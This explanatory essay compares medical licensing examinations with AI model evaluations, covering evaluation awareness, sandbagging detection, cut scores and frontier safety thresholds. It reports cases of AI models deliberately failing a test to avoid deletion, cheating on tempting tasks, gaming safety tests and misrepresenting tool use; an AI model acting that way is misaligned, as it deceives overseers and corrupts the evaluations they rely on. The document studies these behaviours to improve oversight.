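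IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid being deleted. Nobody had instructed it to preserve itself, but the situation gave it a reason to fail. The case therefore doesn't show how often a model would underperform in an ordinary evaluation.

A score can be suspiciously low. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random should get about 25 right, and would get 10 or fewer less than once in a thousand tests. A score that low suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Testers can also train the model briefly on solved examples. If its score jumps after only a few, it probably had the skill already, though after many examples it may have learned something new. AISI has tested ten detection methods in an "auditing game", an exercise in which auditors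 try to identify models that underperform on purpose.

### How often models recognize a test

Students at an OSCE always know they are being examined, while Rethans and colleagues' doctors never recognized the patients who visited them. AI models fall in between. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked leading models to classify transcripts as evaluations or real use, and Donnelly and colleagues report that the models did much better than chance.

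This result shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they do so unprompted while working on a task. Researchers therefore also count how often models mention being tested without being asked, and look for signs in the models' internal activity that they recognize a test.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models, reported in Anthropic's *system card*, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only these spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness fell by about four-fifths.

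IAPS cites the same system card but gives the identification rates as 72% and 80%. The two pairs of figures probably come from different tests or ways of counting, so neither is a general recognition rate. Evaluators also need to report how often a model mistakes real use for a test, because a model that always answered "test" would identify every evaluation.

Internal measurements are also hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used *probes*, simple programs trained to classify a model's internal activity. At the best layer of each of six models, probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that a probe given one prompt of each kind would rank the evaluation prompt higher more than 70% of the time. But evaluation prompts often look different from ordinary requests, and a probe might detect that difference even if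 the model never treated the prompt as a test.

To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two newer kinds of method on its internal activity. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

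The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests. When the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. On one set of agent tasks, however, the symbol appeared only 0.4% of the time even when they told the model this, so its absence there doesn't show that the model failed to recognize the test.

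The newest system card figures for test awareness are higher than earlier ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic counted a transcript only if an examination of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. *Overview*, a summary of the earlier Mythos Preview card, gives about 29%, but that figure counts transcripts in which the model privately considered whether it was in a test, so it isn't directly comparable.

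In their own tests of Claude models, AISI's researchers also track unprompted awareness of being tested (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that this awareness had risen in Chinese models from near zero to close to American levels within months.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

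A model can recognize a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, evaluators can't correct the results:

observed rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a, the share of runs in which the agent recognizes the test, is 40%, and the agent hides its mistakes in 5% of all runs. If it hides them in 0.5% of the runs where it recognizes the test, the rate in the other runs is 8%. If awareness makes no difference, the rate is 5% in both groups. If the agent hides them in 9.5% of the runs where it recognizes the test, perhaps because it treats the test as a game, the rate in the other runs is 2%.

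Comparing runs where models recognize the test with runs where they don't can be misleading, because the recognized scenarios may be more extreme or artificial. Experimenters therefore keep the task the same and change what they tell the model.

OpenAI researchers did this in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use, so the evaluations made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the evaluation was testing.

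Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to the results, but telling them its purpose made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This suggests that an agent's belief about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested. The comparison with real use is less certain, because real situations may be easier than the evaluation tasks even when they require the same kind of decision.

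The results of a smaller experiment seem to conflict with this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment.

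Fable 5.2 had a low cheating rate on obvious traps, but it also cheated on a flawed coding task that nobody had designed as a trap. A test made only of obvious traps could therefore make it look more honest than it is.

In earlier experiments, awareness of being tested affected models' behavior to different degrees. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which researchers adjusted models' internal awareness of a test, and the effect on safety-related behavior differed between models in size and direction. In another, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. But a 2026 study of openly available reasoning models found that the same kind of change had small effects at most. Because the results vary so much, evaluators can't use the effect measured in one model to correct the scores of another.

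Evaluators can test each new model on the same scenarios described in several ways, including one that gives no hint of a test. Telling a model that a situation is real may not help, since that statement can itself look like part of a test. Records of real use are a better comparison where they exist, although they may contain few situations where the agent could do serious harm.

In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to point out a suspected test but encourages it to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. Checking that it does can require many runs. If a behavior occurs in 5% of runs under one description of the situation and 8% under another, evaluators would need about 1,050 independent runs under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many runs reuse the same few scenarios.

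## Checking scores against performance in practice

Evaluators can control every test condition and still not know whether high scorers do better work. The Dutch doctors who did more in an announced test did not tend to do more when unannounced patients came to their offices. To support the extrapolation inference, evaluators have to compare scores with something outside the test.

The most direct way to check exam scores is to follow people into practice and see whether those with higher scores do better, but this can take years. Comparing scores with an independent measure, such as an expert's opinion of the same work, is quicker. Researchers can also compare the scores of groups that should differ, such as residents and students, but Cook and Hatala warned that this is weak evidence.

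### Examination scores and patient complaints

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's national clinical skills examination, a 20-case OSCE, between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practice in Ontario or Quebec. Over an average of 6.5 years per doctor, regulators investigated and upheld 696 patient complaints, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one upheld against them.

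The table compares doctors whose scores were two standard deviations apart, after adjusting for sex, specialty, province and country of training. A figure of 1.38 means the lower-scoring doctors had 38% more complaints.

| Score | Relative complaint rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical examination: communication | 1.38 | 1.18 to 1.61 |
| Clinical examination: history and physical examination | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.16 |
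| Clinical examination: problem solving | 1.02 | 0.88 to 1.19 |
| Written examination: clinical decisions | 1.51 | 1.25 to 1.84 |
| Written examination: multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.03 to 1.50 |

Only the communication part of the three-part clinical examination predicted complaints. The total score was a weaker predictor (1.19, interval 1.00 to 1.42), so anyone who looked only at totals could have missed most of the relationship.

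This may be because patients notice rudeness more easily than a poor physical examination. But the history and problem-solving scores didn't predict complaints about quality of care either, while the written score for clinical decisions did. Tamblyn and colleagues point out that the written questions on decisions covered only the steps where a mistake could harm the patient, and suggest choosing cases and checklist items for the clinical examination in the same way.

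The true relationship with communication is probably stronger than 1.38, because examiners assessed communication in only three or four of the 20 cases and the score's reliability was 0.41. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that a pass-fail decision on communication would need 10 to 14 cases.

Even so, the score could not reliably predict which individual doctors would receive complaints. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter, so most doctors in both groups went years without one. Specialty made more difference than the score, since surgeons had 2.4 times as many complaints as medical specialists. The study supports testing communication before licensing, but it doesn't show that failing low scorers would prevent many complaints.

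A more recent study found a similar pattern in ratings given during training. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) followed 9,340 doctors. Those rated below the graduation target for professionalism and communication in their last year of training were more likely to receive patient complaints in their first year of practice.

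### A review of 18 studies

*Do coursework summative assessments predict clinical performance?* (Terry, Hing and colleagues, 2017) reviews 18 studies that compared course examinations with later clinical performance. Fifteen of the studies included an OSCE, and 12 of those found a statistically significant relationship. OSCE scores explained between 1.4% and 39.7% of the variation in later performance, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.12 to 0.63. The three studies that found no significant relationship were the smallest, with 30, 48 and 50 students.

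These results are weaker evidence about practice than they look. Three of the OSCE studies measured "clinical performance" with another staged examination. Many others used supervisors' ratings, and none of the 18 studies reported trying to keep the raters unaware of students' examination results. A supervisor who knows a student did badly may look harder for mistakes. The studies also used 16 different measures of performance, which makes it hard to tell whether the correlations varied because of the examinations or the measures.

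The two strongest relationships came from long examinations, one with 18 five-minute stations and the other with 35 two-minute stations. Longer examinations are more reliable, which may help them predict performance in practice. However, one was for medical students and the other for dental students, whose outcome measure was a score for completed procedures, so length may not be the reason.

### Following only those who passed

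Medical schools can usually track later performance only for students who passed, because the others don't go on to treat patients. The lowest scores are therefore missing from the comparison, a problem researchers call *range restriction*. The remaining scores vary less, which shrinks their correlation with later performance even if the test works well.

If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter around it, the correlation among those who passed is

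r(passed) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among all test takers, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those who passed divided by the standard deviation among all test takers. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.50.

| Share who pass | u | Correlation among those who passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
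| 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Range restriction is therefore a serious problem when few people pass and a minor one when nearly everyone does. Only 6.7% of the Canadian doctors failed at their first attempt, and 52 of them never passed but were licensed anyway while the rules were changing. According to the Medical Council of Canada (2009), clinical examination scores still spanned about seven standard deviations among doctors who entered practice. This means range restriction can explain little of the weak prediction there.

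It can matter much more for AI agents, because companies tend to release only their best ones. But an airline, unlike a medical school, can run a rejected agent in *shadow mode*, as in its earlier month-long trial, while staff handle the real requests. The rejected agent supplies the low end of the range without harming any customers.

Agreement between benchmarks can't replace evidence of performance in practice. *One Capability or Many?* (Louis Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks. Four were meant to represent paid work, but none of the 12 measured what happened when someone used a model at work. Newer models tend to score higher on everything, and release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore rise together over time even if neither benchmark predicts useful work.

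### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, compared benchmark scores with an independent measure. Its study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, is about pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. The project's maintainers decide whether to accept, or *merge*, each one, whereas the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, accepts any change that passes its automated tests.

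METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell reviewers who had written each change, and asked them to decide as they would in real life, but to ignore missing tests.

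The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR treated 68% as the highest rate any author could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

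Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others introduced bugs elsewhere in the code or didn't fix the problem, so style explains only part of the gap. The gap varied by project, from 18.3 points at scikit-learn to 43.1 at pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it's unclear whether the larger gap there reflects a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

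The adjusted gap is less certain than METR's published margins indicate, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 human-written changes and could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The two published gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the automated tests and that, before adjustment, maintainers would have accepted about 23% of the models' changes. With those figures, the baseline's uncertainty alone would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points.

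METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests. It checked 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected a good change. But it didn't choose those tasks at random, and OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found many tests that required details of one particular solution. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failed changes, the real gap is smaller.

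METR lists several other limits:

- The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.
- The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognized some old human-written changes.
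- All the runs used one scaffold, and newer models might do better.

METR also found that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The study refutes the claim that an agent scoring 60% can produce acceptable fixes for 60% of such problems in a single attempt. It does not establish whether the benchmark ranks agents correctly, or how much work agents save someone who is willing to send a change back for revision.

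### Benchmark gains and finished work

The newest comparison, Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (November 2026), follows developers on their own projects. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after it with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

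Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also studied developers who moved to a newer model in five ordinary upgrades. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points, with an interval from a 1.9-point fall to a 0.2-point rise. Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

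These results are a poor test of whether the better model wrote better code. Before the upgrades, developers already merged 94.5% of their pull requests, so a perfect model could have added only 5.5 points. In a sample from the suspension study, authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes even when humans had written them. A model could write much better code by the maintainers' standards without changing how often developers merge their own work.

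Hua thinks the effect is small mainly because developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. That would explain the high merge rate, but developers might also finish the same tasks faster or with less checking with the newer model, and the data don't measure this. The data also cover only pull requests that named the model, about 1% of merged ones made with Claude Code. The findings are still evidence against the claim that an 11-point gain on the benchmark will mean many more merged changes.

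Randomized trials can measure time saved, but they have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. At the time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. In a second trial, reported in February (METR, 2026), ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no change.

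METR considers the second trial unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. As with range restriction, the missing cases distort the result, although here they weren't excluded by a test.

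Other evidence suggests much larger gains. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. He bases this on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. His estimate compares working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't conflict with Hua's finding about switching between two strong models. It also depends on how much the extra code is worth.

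Developers' decisions to merge changes are an imperfect measure of quality, as *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found for changes that agents said would make software faster. Of 30 merged changes the researchers examined, 18 delivered the promised gain, 3 fell short, and 9 gave no significant gain or made things worse. The acceptance rate also depended on the agent's history with the project, rising from about a third to 70% as the agent's record improved.

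Agents can do worse than people on one outcome and better on another. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), maintainers merged 54.4% of agents' performance changes and 73.3% of people's. But Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers later reversed merged changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as those by people. The two studies covered different kinds of work, and maintainers may have screened agents' changes more strictly before merging them. Evaluators therefore need to choose the outcome that matches their claim before they see the data.

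### Follow-up when the outcome is rare

An airline can count wrong bookings within weeks, but a developer that wants to know whether a model will ever help someone cause a disaster can't wait for disasters to check its evaluation. It has to use more common, less serious outcomes, as the Canadian researchers did. None of the 696 complaints led to the immediate loss of a license, but there were enough of them to compare with scores.

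*Monitored deployment* gives the strongest evidence about behavior that occurs often enough to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers used it to check predictions made before release. They removed identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at the real rates.

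Among misbehaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could also test OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older method.

It predicted exact rates less well. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, a forecast can be several times too high or low without lowering the correlation much. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases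 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses a kind of deception in both sets of conversations, the forecast will look accurate. People should therefore read a random sample from each set.

No such method can rule out very rare events. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. If evaluators check n independent conversations and find no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. If they find none in a million, the rate could still be 3 per million, which would mean 300 failures in the next 100 million conversations.

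*Near misses* are dangerous actions that someone or something stopped, such as a refund to a stranger that the booking system blocked. They happen more often than harm does, so evaluators can learn from them sooner. But they are useful only if they have the same causes as the serious failures. An agent that often triggers a block by mistyping account numbers may be no more likely than others to steal money.

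Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test. They are a poor basis for calculating failure rates, because many failures go unreported and the number of uses is often unknown. A company that looks harder for failures will also report more of them. A lack of reports is evidence of safety only if someone would probably have noticed any failures.

Outside evaluators can combine these sources. METR's June 2026 progress report describes a risk assessment that used benchmarks, open-ended tasks, and information from companies about how they use agents internally. The assessment also covered incidents and cases where expected evidence was missing.

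### A minimal follow-up design

The airline could check its claim about single-booking changes with a fairly small study.

1. *Write down the prediction before release.* In the airline's earlier trial, 7% of the agent's proposed changes were wrong. It expects customers to catch some of these when they confirm, so it predicts that fewer than 5% of completed changes will be wrong. It also defines "wrong" and records the version of the model and scaffold.
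2. *Check a random sample.* Staff review 600 completed changes and contact customers where the record is unclear. They don't know the agent's test scores. Reviewing only complaints would miss customers who haven't noticed the mistake yet.
3. *Keep a rejected agent in shadow mode.* Both agents propose actions for the same few hundred requests, and staff grade the proposals without knowing which agent made them.
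4. *Log near misses and test the monitor.* The airline records every blocked action. It also plants some known violations in a test copy of the system, to find out how many the monitor catches.

The airline should also decide in advance which results would show that its prediction was wrong. If 45 of the 600 changes are wrong, the true rate is probably between 5.6% and 10%, and the prediction has failed. If 18 are wrong, the rate is probably between 2% and 4.7%, and the prediction holds. If 30 are wrong, the airline can't tell and needs a larger sample.

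The shadow comparison tests a different claim, that the airline's evaluation distinguishes good agents from bad ones. That claim fails if the rejected agent does as well on real requests as the released one, in a sample large enough to detect a difference that matters. The released agent may still be good enough to use, but the airline would need a better test before choosing its next agent.

No one can prove that something never happens, and one confirmed refund to a stranger would disprove the airline's claim of "never". The airline could instead claim that this happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. To support that claim, it would need to check about 300,000 conversations and find no cases. If its monitor catches only 80% of planted violations, it would need about 375,000, assuming the monitor catches real violations as often as planted ones.

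## Setting the threshold and weighing the two kinds of error

The airline's follow-up study can show whether more than 5% of completed changes are wrong, but someone has to decide whether 5% is good enough and what to do about agents whose error rates are close to that limit.

*Standard setting* explains Kane's distinction between a standard and a passing score. A *standard* is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and a *passing score*, or cut score, is the point on a particular test that examiners use to represent it. For example, the standard might be "can safely take a history" and the cut score 60 out of 100. If the stations get harder, the cut score has to fall to keep the standard the same.

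*Assessing professional competence in optometry* (Backhouse, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2021) describes how examiners in Australia and New Zealand set the cut score for optometrists trained overseas. They repeat 20 multiple-choice questions from one exam paper to the next, use them to compare the papers' difficulty, and adjust the cut score so that passing always takes the same ability. AI developers need a similar check. If a developer swaps in harder hacking tasks but keeps the old danger threshold, a model skilled enough to cross it on the old tasks can score below it on the new ones.

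### Two ways to find a cut score

In the *Angoff method*, expert judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent. According to *Insights into the Angoff method*, each judge estimates what share of such candidates would get each item right and adds up the estimates. The cut score is the average of the judges' totals. Here is an invented example for an asthma station with four checklist items.

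| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about inhalers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Asks about smoking | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Asks about earlier admissions | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Asks about allergies | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The average total is 2.67 items out of 4, so the cut score is 67%.

Judges can be badly wrong about how candidates perform. These three expect about 70% of barely competent candidates to ask about smoking, but only a third of all the students at Harden's asthma station answered the question about cigarettes correctly. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate such probabilities. In a modified version of the method, judges see each other's estimates and then revise their own. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion brought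 judges' estimates closer to each other but no closer to candidates' real results. Judges therefore also need to see some real results.

The standard-setting method can change a pass mark substantially. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, Yim and Shin (2020) had 16 nursing professors set cut scores for two mock versions of Korea's nursing licensing examination. The resulting cut scores were 74.4 and 76.8, compared with the traditional 60%. In *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, by contrast, a modified Angoff procedure substantially reduced the number of failures. There is no correct cut score to check either result against, and *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* notes that the cut score depends on both the method and the panel.

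*Borderline regression* uses real performances instead of imagined ones. At each station, the examiner fills in the checklist and also gives an overall rating, such as 1 for fail, 2 for borderline, 3 for pass and 4 for good. Suppose five candidates get these results:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checklist score | 50 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 80 |

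The straight line that fits them best is

checklist score = 40 + 10 × rating

A borderline rating of 2 gives 60, which becomes the cut score. The same calculation gave 72 at one real station in *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 surgical trainees, and the calculation gave pass marks from 37 to 55 across eight stations. A fixed mark of 50 would have been too strict at some stations and too lenient at others.

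The airline could use either method. Its staff have seen plenty of barely acceptable service, and they could rate 100 transcripts in a few days. Both methods are much harder to use for dangerous skills, because nobody has seen many models that are only just able to help make a weapon, whereas examiners have seen hundreds of barely competent students. Borderline regression also needs performances from both sides of the threshold, and a developer may have none from the dangerous side.

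### When strength can offset weakness

Examiners also have to decide how to combine several scores. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* describes two kinds of rule. Under a *compensatory* rule, only the overall score counts, so a candidate can make up for a bad station with a good one. Under a *conjunctive* rule, the candidate has to pass each part. Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), the twelve-patient test that the United States dropped after the pandemic, was conjunctive. According to *Making the grade*, candidates had to pass the clinical encounter, communication and spoken English parts in the same sitting.

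Compensatory scores tend to be more reliable because bad luck on one part matters less. A strict conjunctive rule can fail nearly everyone. Nine of the 13 surgical trainees passed when only the total counted, and nine still passed when they also had to pass at least half of the eight stations. Only one passed every station, so requiring all eight would have failed at least six of the seven senior trainees, all of whom passed under the other two rules.

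A mixed rule avoids this problem. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a test for health workers in Nigeria learning to insert a contraceptive device. To pass, they had to get 80% of the ordinary steps and 100% of the critical ones right. Anyone who failed got more teaching and another attempt. The airline could accept some clumsy explanations but fail any agent that refunds a stranger, however well it does everything else.

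Safety claims usually need a conjunctive rule for the failures that matter most, meaning that the model must pass every test for them. A model that can hack into hospitals isn't safe to release just because it can't help with biological weapons. But each extra test adds another chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Developers can retest a flagged model, as long as they decide beforehand how much evidence would clear it. Otherwise they could keep testing until they get the answer they want.

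### Scores close to the line

Suppose a student scores 63 against a cut score of 60, and the standard error is 3.2 points, about what the variance components imply for the 18-station examination in Mexico City. The 95% interval is

63 ± 1.96 × 3.2 = 56.7 to 69.3

The student passed, but the true score could easily be below 60. A student whose true score was exactly 60 would get 63 or more about 17% of the time.

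This doesn't mean that 17% of the students who pass are incompetent, because that share depends on how many weak students take the test and how far below the line they are. *Modelling the rate of trainees transitioning to Fellowship before achieving competence* finds a related mistake in the case for dropping Australia and New Zealand's psychiatry OSCE. The original analysis used a 95% confidence interval to estimate how often unready trainees would pass by chance, but a confidence interval can't show that.

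Examiners can reduce false passes by raising the cut score. In *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, they added one standard error, calculated as

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 6.4 and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error of measurement is 3.2 points, so adding one standard error would raise a cut score of 60 to 63.2.

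| Student's true score | Chance of passing at 60 | Chance of passing at 63.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 27% | 5% |
| 64 | 89% | 60% |

The higher pass mark fails most of the students who are slightly too weak, but also 40% of those with a true score of 64. Only a more precise test can reduce both errors at once. A school can add precision by giving extra stations only to students near the pass mark, which *Making students' marks fair* calls sequential testing.

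Where to put the line depends on which mistake is worse. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real danger, a developer should act when the probability of danger is above

F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger reaches 5%. Nobody can calculate this ratio precisely for a catastrophe, but waiting until danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

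For dangerous skills, the safety margin goes below the threshold instead of above it. A model that scores 57 on a test with a danger threshold of 60 and the same standard error has an interval of 50.7 to 63.3, so its developer can't rule out that it has crossed the threshold. Weak elicitation would make a missed danger more likely, since the interval covers only chance error.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

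Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Each company sets its own, but all three include one for AI that automates AI research, which makes the frameworks fairly easy to compare.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
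|---|---|---|---|
| Automation threshold | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
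| What triggers action | The company's overall judgment, with no set test score | A preset result on automated tests prompts a review | An "alert threshold", based on tests, expert opinion or other information, prompts a closer assessment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |

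The definitions are similar but could classify the same speedup differently. If automation tripled the speed of AI progress, that could meet Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speedup. Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for AI that has "substantially" accelerated progress, but doesn't specify how much acceleration that means.

The three documents describe these thresholds as standards, in Kane's sense, and leave the cut scores to be worked out elsewhere. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI sets scores beforehand for its automated tests but treats them as indications. Its safety group can order deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts, and weighs all the evidence. Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges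 that the model is still far from the real danger level and the risk is acceptable. That may be reasonable for an early warning, but outsiders can't tell a sensible adjustment from a convenient one unless the company publishes its reasons. *Psychometrics for physicians* notes that professional examiners are expected to document how the pass mark was set and the qualifications of the people who set it.

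The frameworks also let companies consider competitors' models when making decisions about releases and safeguards. Google DeepMind counts a release as less risky if equally capable models with weaker protections are already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust have to approve any decision that depends heavily on such comparisons. Examiners would call this a relative standard because the result depends partly on how others did, so a medical school that used one could pass a dangerous student if the rest of the class was worse.

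The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change between versions of a policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if its safeguards weren't ready in time. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

Companies can act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research, but said that this was getting harder to establish and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

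OpenAI acted on similar uncertainty in August. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two danger levels. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI tightened its security and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules. The 2025 framework called for halting all further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, but at this point OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was Critical.

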